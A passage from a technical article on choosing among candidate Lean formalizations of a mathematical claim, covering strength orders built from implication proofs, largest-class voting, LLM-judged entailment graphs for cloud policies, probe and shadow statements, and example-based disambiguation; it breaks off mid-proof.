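With transitivity, one false acceptance can merge two classes. Suppose a pool has two classes of four candidates each, which gives 16 pairs with one candidate from each class. If the program wrongly accepts 1% of such pairs, which is about BEq+'s rate on ProofNetVerif, it merges the classes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.15.

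A compromise is to accept a class only if it would stay connected if any one confirmed pair were removed. Two classes then merge only if the program makes at least two mistakes.

| Rule for forming a class | Four equivalent candidates stay together | Two classes of four merge wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Any chain of confirmed pairs | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| A chain that survives losing any one pair | 0.38 | about 0.01 at most |
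| Every pair confirmed | 0.08 | practically 0 |

The middle rule misses more than half of the correct groupings. It seems better to accept any chain at first, and then recheck any pair whose removal would split a class, because only there could a single mistake have merged two classes.

False acceptances do even more damage when the classes are already ordered. In the running pool, E implies A and A implies C. One false proof that C implies E would complete a cycle and put all three in one class, grouping the trivialized C with the extreme value theorem. Acar and Goldweber describe a similar asymmetry when a language model guides a search through their ordered policies. Wrongly rejecting a step may leave the search with a policy that is stricter than necessary, while wrongly accepting one may let an unsafe system pass. Leaving a doubtful implication unresolved is usually safer than accepting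 it.

### What to do with an unresolved implication

The cheapest actions come first:

1. **Compile the file with both proofs left as `sorry`.** If it fails, fix the names, imports or definitions and run the check again.
2. **Look for a chain.** Other proofs may already connect the two candidates. Established failures spread too: if S does not imply T, nothing that S implies can imply T.
3. **Try to refute each candidate alone.** A counterexample to the goal, together with a proof of the antecedent, refutes the implication. If the antecedent is the false one, mark it as false and don't derive anything from the contradiction.
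4. **Read the audit's reason if it refused a proof.** Give the reason to the prover and allow a few revisions. If the same objection survives every revision, the statements may really differ at that point.
5. **Change the prover before extending the time limit.** After a fixed search, use a language model with instructions to derive the goal from the antecedent.
6. **Look for an interpretation or an object that separates the statements.** Start with two or three elements, the empty set and other extreme cases. Record which library facts the interpretation respects, since it shows only that the implication doesn't follow from logic and those facts.
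7. **Leave the implication unresolved.** Record the provers, time limits and audit results, and show the gap in the order as a question mark. Call the two candidates incomparable only after establishing that both directions fail under the chosen relation.

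## Build the order and read what it shows by itself

For each ordered pair of candidates, the checks have proved the implication, refuted it or left it unresolved. Turning these verdicts into a strength order is mechanical. It is harder to work out how much the order shows when nobody knows which candidate is correct.

### From verdicts to an order

The construction works for any implication relation that is reflexive and transitive, as logic-only implication and SemantEq derivation both are.

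1. Draw an arrow from S to T for each proof that S implies T.
2. Add the arrows that follow by transitivity.
3. Put two candidates in the same class if arrows run both ways between them.
4. Draw an arrow from one class to another if a member of the first implies a member of the second. Every member of the first then implies every member of the second.
5. Add "False" at the top, because it implies everything, and "True" at the bottom, because everything implies it.
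6. Put a question mark wherever an arrow is missing and no refutation explains why.

The classes can't form a loop, because classes on a loop would imply each other and step 3 would have merged them.

Acar and Goldweber build graphs of security policies in this way. Their solver decides whether each policy implies the other, so an arrow in their graphs means "strictly stronger". In Lean, an arrow means only "at least as strong" until someone refutes the converse, so two classes joined by a one-way arrow may turn out to be the same class.

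### The running pool in order

To check whether one version implies another by logic alone, we have to decide which definitions to unfold. Here we replace "K is nonempty" with "some x is in K", and "K is empty" with "no x is in K". We leave the other terms, such as "compact", "continuous" and "at most", as symbols whose meaning can change with the interpretation.

Four proofs are enough to produce all the arrows. Two are the earlier Lean proofs of A from B and of C from A, which use no library theorems. The other two prove D from C and from E, which works because D's hypotheses contradict each other by logic alone. Transitivity adds three more arrows, making seven of the 20 possible.

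The other 13 implications fail. Four interpretations refute them all, because each one refutes every implication from a statement it makes true to one it makes false.

| Interpretation | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Usual meanings | A, C, D, E | B |
| No set is compact, and every function is upper semicontinuous | A, B, C, D | E |
| Every set is compact | C, D, E | A, B |
| "At most" never holds | D, E | A, B, C |

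In the second row, E fails for the function on [0, 1] that equals x for x < 1 and 0 at x = 1. The third row uses the interpretation that separated C from A earlier. In the last row, E is true only because its hypothesis a ≤ b never holds.

Without the arrows that follow from others, the order looks like this:

```text
         False
        /     \
       B       E
       |       |
       A       |
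       |       |
       C       |
        \     /
       D = True
```

D is in the same class as "True". Every candidate in that class is provable by logic alone, so it makes no mathematical claim. C is above that class because proving it requires one fact about numbers, that every number is at most itself.

If we unfolded fewer definitions and left "nonempty" and "empty" as unrelated symbols, D would be A with an extra hypothesis and would be incomparable with C and E. If we unfolded every definition, there would be nothing left to reinterpret. Mathlib's theorems follow from those definitions, so logic-only implication would become unrestricted implication again, and A, C, D and E would merge.

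There is also no arrow from E to A, although the construction of g proves that E implies A. That proof uses facts about the exponential function, which logic-only implication doesn't allow. Under a relation that allows this proof but still excludes proofs from a contradiction, B and E would be side by side at the top, with A, C and D in a chain below both.

### Hypotheses and conclusions

The direction rule can't rank two theorems when one has both weaker hypotheses and a weaker conclusion than the other.

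Suppose a candidate F assumes that K is compact and f is upper semicontinuous, and concludes only that f is bounded above on K. F covers more cases than A but has a weaker conclusion, and neither implies the other by logic alone. A and E have the same conclusion but incomparable hypotheses.

Program specifications have the same two parts. A precondition describes the inputs that a specification covers, and a postcondition describes what the program guarantees about its output. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written specifications for 125 Java programs with those generated by SpecGen, an earlier tool that uses a language model. A verifier accepted 107 of the generated pairs of preconditions and postconditions. Of these, 37 (34.6%) were incomplete, meaning that they covered fewer inputs or guaranteed less than the human versions. Another 29 (27.1%) were better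 in one part and worse in the other, so the comparison couldn't rank them.

The better parts of two incomparable candidates can be combined, but the combination may fail verification. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) combines candidates this way for unsafe Rust code, which can bypass some of the compiler's memory checks. Its program takes the weakest precondition and the strongest postcondition among the verified candidates, even if they come from different candidates. It then verifies the combination and tries another if that fails.

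The second verification is necessary because combining the hypotheses of one true statement with the conclusion of another can produce a false one. Combining F's hypotheses with A's conclusion gives the statement that every upper semicontinuous function on a compact set attains a maximum, which is false for the empty set. Even a true combination could be stronger than the English sentence.

If two versions have the same conclusion, it is always safe to assume both sets of hypotheses. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, prove a version of this for controllers, which are programs that must keep certain guarantees as long as their environment meets certain assumptions. If a controller can keep its guarantees under either of two sets of assumptions, it can also keep them when both sets hold. Combining the hypotheses of A and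 E gives the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval attains its maximum. A and E each imply this theorem, so it belongs below both in the order. Combining hypotheses can't repair a pool whose candidates are all too weak.

### How often Lean can supply an arrow

The SemantEq experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the direction is often recoverable when two statements differ. They counted the pairs for which each method certified exactly one direction:

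| Method | 104 non-equivalent pairs | 407 equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 26 | 29 |
| SemantEq-Eval | 34 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol told to take shortcuts, audited | 49 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol told to rewrite only, audited | 70 | 51 |

The audited model certified one direction for 70 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs (67%) with its best prompt for this purpose. Each certificate shows which statement is at least as strong. The rate may be lower in an ordinary pool, because the statements in these pairs were close enough that people had originally taken them to be equivalent.

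The last column shows why a one-way arrow doesn't establish a strict difference. The same prompt gave a one-way certificate for 51 of the 407 equivalent pairs, or 13%. At these rates, if half the pairs in a pool were equivalent, about one in six one-way arrows would connect equivalent candidates. Showing that an arrow is strict requires refuting the converse, for example with an interpretation like those in the table above.

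### Why the order cannot identify the faithful class

The strength order depends only on the candidates. Replacing the English sentence with another one, while keeping the same five formal statements, changes no arrow. But the faithful class does change:

- A is faithful to the extreme value theorem.
- E is faithful to "every upper semicontinuous function on a closed interval attains its maximum".
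- C is faithful to "for every point of a nonempty compact set, a continuous function is at least as large somewhere in the set", which is a pointless theorem but a clear sentence.
- None of the five is faithful to "every continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum".

A rule that uses only the order, or the order and the size of each class, must give the same answer for all four sentences. It can be right for at most one of the first three, and any class it returns is wrong for the last. The same argument applies to any pool with at least two classes, because each class is a faithful translation of some sentence.

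A model given the sentence for E would probably not produce these five candidates, so the pool gives some evidence about its source. But that evidence comes from how models tend to translate, not from the implications. Any rule that chooses a class from the pool alone must therefore assume something about which mistakes models make.

One of Acar and Goldweber's cloud policies, stated in English, requires logging for every method in a stage of Amazon's API Gateway, a service for running web interfaces. Its ten candidates fell into classes of four, three, two and one. The strongest class, with three candidates, required the stage to have at least one method and every method to have logging. The next strongest class, with four, required only that any methods present have logging.

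The two classes differ on whether a stage may have no methods. Amazon treats such a stage as a violation, so the class of three is correct. If Amazon allowed it, the class of four would be correct, with the same ten formulas and the same arrows.

Georgescu and colleagues encounter the same limit when they repair a controller for a mine pump. One repair keeps the rule that the pump turns on when the water is high, and another keeps the rule that it stays off when methane is present. Neither rule implies the other, so logic gives no reason to prefer either repair. Anyone who knows that methane can explode would choose the second repair. They conclude that a program without this knowledge should keep both repairs for a person to judge.

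### What follows without a reference

The order still gives a lower bound on the number of errors. If the English sentence has one intended meaning, and the relation puts all faithful candidates in the same class, then at most one class is faithful. So if the largest class in a pool of n candidates has m members, at least n − m candidates are wrong. For the ten logging policies, we can calculate without reading the English that at least 10 − 4 = 6 are wrong. The actual number is seven, because the correct class has only three members.

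This bound fails if faithful candidates are in separate classes, which can happen when a prover misses an equivalence. It is safer to treat two classes as separate only if someone has refuted an implication between them. If the solver had failed to separate the classes of four and three, as many as seven candidates could have been faithful, and the bound would have been three errors.

The bound also depends on the choice of relation. Unrestricted implication puts A, C, D and E in one class, so it shows only that at least one of the five candidates is wrong. Logic-only implication puts each candidate in its own class, so it shows that at least four are wrong, which is the right number here. But it can also put two faithful wordings of one theorem in different classes, and the bound would then count a correct candidate as an error.

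Each arrow also points to a specific difference that a person can check. For policies, a solver can write the difference as a formula. If u is the stronger policy and v the weaker, the formula is "v and not u", which describes the situations that v allows and u forbids. Let M mean that the stage has a method and L that every method has logging. The difference between the two largest classes is then

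(M → L) ∧ ¬(M ∧ L) = ¬M,

so the only question left for a person is whether a stage without methods is acceptable.

The formula is less useful for theorems, because A is true and "C and not A" is therefore false. Comparing the hypotheses and conclusions is more informative, as is examining the interpretation that separates the two statements. The arrow from B to A marks the added hypothesis that K is nonempty. When every set counts as compact, C remains true but A does not, so C makes no use of compactness, which is suspicious in a translation of a theorem about compact sets.

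Incomparable candidates have no arrow between them. For these, Acar and Goldweber suggest anti-unification, which finds the most specific pattern that two formulas share and leaves a blank wherever they differ. A and E share the pattern "if K is … and f is … on K, then f attains its maximum on K". The first blank stands for "compact and nonempty" in A and "a closed interval" in E, and the second stands for "continuous" in A and "upper semicontinuous" in E. A reader can compare these conditions with the English in a few seconds.

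### Test the two ends

The strongest and weakest candidates are worth testing first, because the results carry over to others. If a candidate is false, every candidate that implies it is also false, so a prover that fails to refute the strongest candidate is unlikely to refute a weaker one. If a candidate has a short proof, everything it implies has a fairly short one, so if the weakest candidate has no easy proof, the stronger ones probably don't either.

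"Easy" has to exclude library theorems about the subject, or A would count as trivial because Mathlib contains the extreme value theorem. C and D pass a much stricter test:

```lean
import Mathlib

-- C, with all its hypotheses removed
example (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x :=
  fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_rfl⟩

-- D's contradictory hypotheses, with False as the conclusion
example (K : Set ℝ) (nonempty : K.Nonempty) (empty : K = ∅) :
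    False :=
  nonempty.ne_empty empty
```

The first proof shows that C's conclusion holds without any of its hypotheses. The second replaces D's conclusion with "False" and still succeeds, so D is vacuous. Wang and colleagues use the same check on program specifications, adding a postcondition that is always false and rejecting the specification if it still passes. This check wouldn't catch C because C's hypotheses are consistent, so both tests are needed.

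Trivial statements are common enough to justify the effort. When Huang and colleagues reran SpecGen with GPT-3.5-turbo, 25% to 33% of the verified specifications had no postcondition or only "true". With DeepSeek-R1, the range was 13% to 19%. Both models are old, so current models may have lower rates.

In the running pool, the tests remove B, C and D, leaving A and E. This elimination assumes that the original claim is true and not trivial, which is reasonable for a textbook theorem but not for a conjecture or an easy exercise. The order gives no basis for choosing between A and E.

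### A pool that is too weak throughout

A pool in which every candidate is too weak can produce a perfectly ordinary order. Suppose that every translation of the extreme value theorem swaps the quantifiers or adds a contradiction, giving these four:

1. C.
2. C without the hypothesis that K is nonempty.
3. C with the extra hypothesis that K is an interval.
4. D.

The first two candidates are equivalent, because C's conclusion concerns only points y in K, and any such point makes K nonempty. They form the strongest and largest class. The third candidate is weaker, and D is the weakest. No candidate is false, so the strongest ones can't be refuted, and only the search for easy proofs gives a warning.

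In other pools, the order shows no sign of a problem. One candidate might state the extreme value theorem for continuous functions on any closed interval, another only for the interval [0, 1], and a third only for polynomials on [0, 1]. All three are true and none has an effortless proof, so the strongest and weakest candidates both pass, even though no candidate covers compact sets in general.

The order compares candidates only with each other, so it can't show how far the strongest one falls short of the claim. Acar and Goldweber had ten pools in which even the strongest candidate fell short.

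### Choosing the largest class

The most common rule that uses only the pool is to choose the largest class. It assumes that the model produces the faithful reading more often than any other.

The 2024 Isabelle study by Li and colleagues tested this rule on ten translations of each problem. Two translations counted as equivalent if provers could show that their hypotheses were equivalent and that their conclusions were equivalent. Each translation's score was the share of the ten in its equivalence class. With GPT-4, the top choice was correct for 42.0% of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, compared with 37.5% when the model ranked its own translations. On miniF2F, another benchmark of competition problems, the rule raised accuracy from 32.9% to 41.1%.

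For five models on two benchmarks, choosing the largest class always beat using the models' own rankings, by 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. This gain is useful but much smaller than GPT-4's gap of about 20 points or more between one try and ten, so the rule probably missed most of the possible gain. On the 111 hardest MATH problems, 24.3% were correct with or without the rule.

The miniF2F figures may also overstate how well the rule works. An automatic check for equivalence to a reference decided which translations were correct, so a translation that provers handle easily was more likely both to join a large class and to count as correct. People judged the MATH translations, but the provers found only about 2.3 equivalences per problem on average there, so many of the winning classes must have been small.

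A large class can also contain a trivialized statement. The check counted a correct translation of "0.666… times 6 is 4" as equivalent to "4 = 4", and voting can't separate statements in the same class.

Taking more samples helps only if the assumption behind the rule is true. Suppose a model produces the faithful reading 40% of the time, one particular misreading 50% of the time and other errors 10% of the time. A single sample is right with probability 0.40. With 100 independent samples, the probability that the faithful class is the largest falls to about 0.13, because more samples make the model's most common reading more likely to win the vote. The same can happen when samples from several models are pooled, if the models share errors.

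The rule gives a five-way tie in the running pool. Real pools can tie too, and 33 of Acar and Goldweber's 152 split pools had no unique largest class. With more samples in the running pool, B could easily win, since the English sentence leaves out "nonempty". The largest class is also wrong for the logging policies, and on the cloud policies it was unsafe in a quarter of the cases that experts judged.

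### Choosing the strongest candidate

The strongest class is not necessarily the correct one, because translation errors don't only weaken a claim. They often strengthen it by dropping a hypothesis or adding a conclusion. In the SemantEq tests, the most common fault among the non-equivalent pairs was an extra claim, which makes the candidate stronger than the reference.

In the running pool, this rule gives B and E, neither of which is faithful. Discarding refuted candidates first removes B and leaves A and E, which is better. But if someone then proves that E implies A, only E remains at the top. The result is then a different theorem, so proving a true implication has made the rule's answer worse.

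| Rule | Running pool, logic only | Running pool, once E implies A | Four weakened versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest class | five-way tie | five-way tie | C and its equivalent |
| Strongest | B and E | B and E | C and its equivalent |
| Strongest not refuted | A and E | E | C and its equivalent |

All three rules give the same wrong answer on the last pool. The third rule also depends on how good the search for counterexamples is. For an open conjecture, a version that is too strong may survive because nobody has found its counterexample.

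Preferring strength makes more sense for program specifications than for translations, where saying more than the original is an error. Wang and colleagues look for the weakest precondition and the strongest postcondition because the program is fixed, and a stronger specification that passes verification gives more information about it. With GPT-5, 48 of their 54 final specifications passed. In 16 of these, the postcondition was stronger than the one a person had written, and the reviewers treated that as at least as good.

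*TheoremForge* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. It prompts a language model to choose the formalization that is easiest to prove while keeping the meaning, and to consider whether a version requires proving a more general result. The candidates are supposed to have already passed a check against the English. If they are all faithful, choosing the easiest saves work and does no harm. But if that check let C and D through, the rule would favor them, because they are the easiest candidates in the running example to prove.

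## Choose a candidate with help from the informal text

Once the tests for false and trivial statements have removed B, C and D, only the English sentence favors A over E, so a person or a model has to read it. The obvious way is to show a model the sentence with one candidate at a time and ask whether they match. Acar and Goldweber ask narrower questions. Their Entailment Graph orders statements by strength, with "False" at the top and "True" at the bottom. A language model, the judge, answers one question for each arrow that a search tries to cross.

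### One question for each arrow

Suppose an arrow leads from u to a weaker candidate v, so that their difference is "v and not u". Let s be the English claim and c the context, meaning background facts that the judge may assume. If u guarantees s, then v also guarantees s exactly when

(v and not u) and c together imply s.

This check is enough because u already covers every other situation that v allows.

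Going the other way uses the formula "if v, then u", which is what someone would have to add to v to get u back. If s guarantees v, then s also guarantees u exactly when

s and c together imply "if v, then u".

The search down starts at "False", which guarantees every claim, and moves to a weaker candidate whenever the judge accepts the check for that arrow. It ends at the weakest candidates that guarantee the claim. The search up starts at "True", which every claim guarantees, and ends at the strongest candidates that the claim guarantees. A rule that a program will enforce should come from the search down, because then everything the rule allows satisfies the claim. A fact that other people will rely on should come from the search up. A faithful translation must both guarantee the claim and be guaranteed by it, so ideally the two searches end at the same class.

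In the payment example, the context changes where the two searches end. Suppose the service handles credit cards on an open network, where no list of approved addresses can cover all customers, and must follow an industry standard that requires proof of authorization for each payment. Both searches then end at mutual certificates plus a signed token. Suppose instead that the context includes only a regulatory requirement for two independent layers of protection. The search down then ends at two policies, certificates with a token and certificates with an approved address, while the search up ends at certificates alone.

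The gap between the results can be written as a formula. Let Suff be the results of the search down joined by "or", and Nec the results of the search up joined by "and". What stays ambiguous is

Nec and not Suff and c.

A situation that satisfies Suff certainly complies with the claim, one that violates Nec certainly doesn't, and this formula describes the rest. In the example with two layers, it describes systems where every request has a certificate, but at least one request has no token and at least one, possibly a different one, comes from an unapproved address. The policy's author therefore has to decide whether some other second layer would be enough. If no situation satisfies the formula, Suff and Nec both mean the same as the claim in that context.

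### What the proofs guarantee

Acar and Goldweber prove that if the judge accepts only true checks, every result of the search down guarantees the claim, and the claim guarantees every result of the search up. They checked the proofs in Lean. The theorem holds for any pool. If no candidate guarantees the claim, the search down stays at "False", and the program should report that it found nothing suitable.

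If the judge also accepts every true check, the results are exactly the weakest and strongest candidates that qualify. The search down also recovers the claim itself if the claim is equivalent to some of the candidates joined by "or", and the search up does if the claim is equivalent to some of them joined by "and".

No proof can show that the judge has understood the English, so this remains an assumption. Under the theorem, it applies to many small questions about differences between candidates instead of one large question about a candidate, and only false acceptances matter for safety.

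### The logging policy again

In the pool for the API Gateway logging rule, only the strongest class, which has three members, requires a stage to have a method. The largest class, which has four, comes next in order of strength.

The search down starts at the class of three. Moving to the class of four would also allow stages without methods. Nothing in the rule or its context indicates that such a stage complies, so the judge rejects the step. The two weaker classes also allow stages without methods, so the search ends at the class of three. The search up climbs from the weakest class to the class of four. Going further would require every stage to have a method, which the judge also rejects. The ambiguity formula is "the stage has no methods".

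Since the policy is for enforcement, the program chooses the class of three, which is correct for Amazon's service. Choosing the largest class would have let through a stage with no logging. If Amazon allowed empty stages but the context omitted this, the program would have made the same choice, and the result would have been safe but stricter than the rule.

### How well it worked on cloud policies

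The judge receives both candidates and the formulas for their difference. It describes the difference in English and looks for a counterexample. The search follows the arrow from one candidate to the other only if the judge accepts the move in at least three of five attempts. In one case, a rule required certain virtual machines to be of a particular type and to run in a suitable network. In all five attempts, the judge rejected the weaker candidate, which would have let a template leave the machine's type blank.

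For the 20 split pools in their first study, Acar and Goldweber deployed templates on Amazon's service to determine what each policy allows, and an expert graded the choices. They compared using the graph with choosing the largest class, having a model pick one after seeing all the candidates, and asking the same judge separately whether each whole candidate guarantees the claim.

| Method | Matches the expert's choice | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
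|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest class | 8 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Model's own pick | 10 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Same judge without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative comparison. A perfect judge would do equally well with or without the graph, so the difference comes from this judge's errors on large and small questions. In three of the 20 cases, the judge accepted a weak candidate but rejected a stronger one that implies it.

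The second study had 152 split pools and no expert to grade every choice. A model reviewed the graph's picks, and people inspected the 13 it flagged. Three were unsafe although the pool contained a better candidate. Two came from versions of one policy that requires encryption to be set to "ENABLED". The judge also allowed "enabled", which Amazon's schema doesn't recognize, so the data would have stayed unencrypted. In the third, the judge read the remark "Node.js and Python only" as limiting the rule to those languages, and so allowed a Java function that can't be deployed. The other ten were the pools with no adequate candidate, where the program returned a candidate anyway. The graph was safe on at most 139 of the 152 pools (91%) if those ten count as failures, or at most 149 (98%) if they count as abstentions, as they do in Acar and Goldweber's main figure.

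They scored each of the other methods on whether its pick was at least as strong as some result of the graph's downward search. The largest class passed for 116 of the 152 pools and the model's own pick for 118. Taking the strongest candidate passed for 126 to 138, depending on how they treated pools with several strongest candidates, and joining all ten candidates with "and" passed for all 152. This measure never penalizes a method for picking a statement that is too strong, so it can't show that the graph finds faithful translations. The 18 matches in the first study are better evidence for that, although that study didn't compare the graph with taking the strongest candidate.

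### Reasons for caution

The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the candidates, judged the arrows and reviewed the results, so a misreading could pass through all three stages unnoticed. Nobody inspected the picks that the review didn't flag. The judge's five attempts were unanimous on 86% of the checks in the first study, but this is weak evidence that its judgments were correct, because one model can repeat the same mistake.

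The samples are also small, and zero failures in 20 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Acar and Goldweber used a solver to test 30 checks that the judge had accepted, with the expert's choice as the claim. Of these, 22 were true, one was false, and seven depended on facts that nobody had formalized. Only eight of the 30 came from the upward search.

The program also skips the first step of the search down. The theorem's search starts from "False", but the program starts from the strongest candidates and assumes that they guarantee the claim, so it returned a candidate even for the ten pools that had no adequate one. The missing check would be easy to add. But "v and not False" is just v, so the judge would have to assess a whole candidate against the English, the kind of question it handled badly without the graph.

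### Why the searches fail on theorems

For policies, "v and not u" usually describes a possible configuration. But if u is a theorem, the formula is a contradiction whatever v is, and a contradiction implies every statement. The downward check therefore passes, and the search moves down to "True".

In the running pool, a judge that knows the mathematics would take the searches along these paths:

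```text
Down:  False → B → A → C → True
Up:    True → C → A
       True → E
```

The step down from A to C passes because "C and not A" is impossible. The steps up to A and E pass because both are true and so follow from any claim. The judge rejects only the step up from A to B, since a false statement can't follow from a true one. The ambiguity formula becomes "A and E and not True", which nothing satisfies, so the method classifies the sentence as perfectly clear and "True" as an adequate translation of it.

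This doesn't contradict Acar and Goldweber's theorems. "True" does guarantee the extreme value theorem if the judge can use all known mathematics, for the same reason that bypass proofs are valid. A weaker judge might notice that C is trivial and wrongly reject the step. That mistake would be useful, but a better mathematician would accept the step.

The remedy is to restrict what the judge may assume. Acar and Goldweber's proofs work for any Boolean algebra of statements, so the searches could use implication by logic alone, with interpretations of the symbols in place of configurations. The judge would then reject the step from A to C, because if every set counted as compact, C would still be true but the English claim would not. But it is odd to ask a model or a person to read an English sentence while pretending that "compact" means something else.

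It seems easier to ask about the parts of a theorem, using ordinary objects:

- **The conclusion.** On the open interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = x satisfies C's conclusion. Does it attain its maximum there? It doesn't, so C's conclusion is too weak.
- **The hypotheses.** Does the English claim cover the set {0, 1}? It does, because the set is compact, but E's hypotheses leave it out.

A candidate is strong enough if its hypotheses hold in every case the claim covers and its conclusion gives everything the claim promises. The judge can check both conditions without knowing whether the theorem is true. The search should still choose among whole candidates, because Acar and Goldweber warn that searching assumptions and guarantees separately isn't sound when the two depend on each other. They tested only policies, so it remains open how well a model would check these conditions for theorems.

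### Probe statements

A probe is a small statement that clearly should, or clearly shouldn't, follow from the English claim. Four probes are enough to single out A in the running example's pool. The table shows which candidates give each probe directly when applied to the probe's set and function.

| Probe | Should it follow? | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) attains its maximum on [0, 1] | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
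| x attains its maximum on {0, 1} | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| x attains its maximum on the empty set | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| The function that is 1 at 0 and 0 elsewhere attains its maximum on [0, 1] | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Mohammad and Sheikh automate this. One model writes and labels probes from the English, and another translates them into Lean. To aim the probes at likely errors, a program alters the claim, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and the first model looks for consequences that distinguish the altered claim from the original. Lean then tries for up to 30 seconds to prove each implication between the candidate and a probe.

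On Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark of deliberately altered theorems, the probes caught 89.6% of the unfaithful versions while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. A language model asked directly about faithfulness caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The probes' verdicts also agreed with experts better than the language model's did on 384 translations written by a model. Mohammad and Sheikh then used the probes to choose among an autoformalizer's candidates. They took the best-scoring of four and asked for a repair if all four scored badly, which reduced the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.4% to 10.3%. Without the repairs, the share stayed around 14% however many candidates they sampled.

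These results are encouraging, but the method uses unrestricted implication. Three of the four probes in the table are true, so every candidate implies them. The probe about the empty set is false, and only B implies it. A, C, D and E would therefore give identical results, including a wrong "yes" on the last probe.

A perfect prover couldn't tell A from C with any set of probes, yet Mohammad and Sheikh report catching 94% of changed quantifiers. Some of those changes presumably made the theorem false, which probes can detect. Catching the rest may depend on the prover's weakness. Their score compares each result with the expected one and treats an unfinished search as a separate result. If Lean can't prove a difficult probe within 30 seconds, that counts against C, but it would count against a faithful candidate too. On model-written translations, 63% of false alarms came from unfinished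 searches. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of these errors, but stronger provers would also find bypass proofs from C to the probes.

Accepting only direct applications of the candidate, as in the table, would avoid the problem but miss some real consequences. An audit like SemantEq-ProofAudit could accept slightly more than direct applications.

Probes also depend on someone thinking of the right example. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced the group with a monoid, a structure whose elements need not have inverses. All the probes passed, and Mohammad and Sheikh conclude that provability can't detect such a change. But if the homomorphism may start from a monoid, the translated theorem is false. One counterexample is the map that sends each word in the letters a and b to its length.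 Only the empty word goes to 0, but a and b both go to 1. A probe about this map would have caught the error.

The labels can also be wrong. A model that leaves out "nonempty" when it translates the extreme value theorem may also label the probe about the empty set as one that should follow, and that label would favor B.

### Shadow statements reviewed by experts

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts can make probes more reliable. It uses 178 problems from postgraduate and research mathematics, each with a reference and a set of "shadows", which are consequences of the reference that together imply it. For example, a theorem that concludes "P and Q" can have one shadow that concludes P and another that concludes Q. A candidate passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it.

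A language model drafted the shadows, and its first draft was complete for 85% of the problems. Experts reviewed the drafts and guided repairs to the incomplete ones. Preparing the checks took about ten minutes per problem, and the same checks can be used on any number of candidates.

Two mathematicians judged 242 compiled outputs from six AI agent setups and found 43 faithful. The shadow checks passed 40 of these and none of the other 199. They missed the remaining three only because the definitions had different names from those in the reference. BEq+ identified only about a fifth of the faithful outputs. The strongest agent tested, which used Claude Opus 4.8, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% of its outputs passed.

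A candidate passes exactly when it is equivalent to the reference, so the shadows can't replace a reference that nobody has written. But they show which part of a claim a candidate gets wrong. Of the strongest agent's 110 outputs that compiled, 20 passed in both directions. Another 20 passed only the check that the shadows imply the candidate, which suggests missing conclusions or added hypotheses. Five passed only the checks that the candidate implies the shadows, which suggests added conclusions or missing hypotheses.

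Each shadow comes with its own proof, so a prover with free use of the library could derive it from any candidate. One way Han and colleagues guard against this is by preparing the proofs for the checks before they see a candidate, which leaves less room to search for a proof that bypasses it. The mathematicians' verdicts suggest that this worked on Han and colleagues' own benchmark.

In their ProofNet results, every output that compiled also passed the checks for six of 16 models. The shadows used in these checks were written by a model, and no expert had needed to revise them. The same pattern would appear if the library could satisfy the checks without the candidate. As evidence against this explanation, the checks matched every expert verdict on the outputs of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, including the unfaithful ones. But the experts didn't grade the outputs of the six models.

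### Show a person an example

A person who knows what the claim should mean may not be able to read Lean. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) describes a program that lets such a person choose a specification by classifying examples. The program takes several specifications, no two of them equivalent, and finds a set of concrete scenarios such that any two specifications disagree on at least one. The person marks each scenario as acceptable or not, and at most one specification fits all the answers.

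In the main example, four rules would each keep employees out of a secure laboratory, and two scenarios are enough to choose among them. If both scenarios are acceptable, the right rule is that no employee's key opens the laboratory, though an employee may have no keys. In general, choosing among N candidates takes at least log₂ N scenarios and at most N − 1, so ten candidates need between four and nine.

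Using the minimum number of scenarios has a drawback when log₂ N is a whole number. With four candidates, for example, two scenarios have four possible pairs of answers, and each pair fits one candidate. Someone who wants none of the four will still end up with one. With more scenarios, some combinations of answers fit no candidate, so the person can find out that the pool is inadequate.

A person can also answer just one question about the last two candidates. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) applies this method to statements about Java code, such as the statement that a list contains the inserted element at the chosen position after an insertion. Two translations of this statement differed only when the inserted element was null, so that is the case to ask about.

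There is little evidence for this step because the question seldom came up. On the largest set, of 416 statements, it came up nine times for each of two models. It led to the right translation all nine times with one and seven times with the other. A program with the correct formal statement, not a person, gave the answers, so the two failures were probably cases in which neither translation was right.

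The same approach can work for theorems if the questions are about objects. Without seeing any of the candidates, a mathematician can say whether the extreme value theorem should cover the empty set, the set {0, 1} or a function with a jump. The answers separate A from B, D and E. Asking whether f(x) = x attains its maximum on the open interval from 0 to 1 separates A from C.

### One proof for two answers

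Many problems ask for a number, and a translation has to include the answer in the theorem. If the question has only one right answer, a translation that can be proved with two different answers must be wrong. Suppose the question is to find the maximum of x(1 − x) on [0, 1], which is 1/4:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, x * (1 - x) ≤ 1 / 4 := by
  intro x _
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]

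example : ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, x * (1 - x) ≤ 1 / 2 := by
  intro x _
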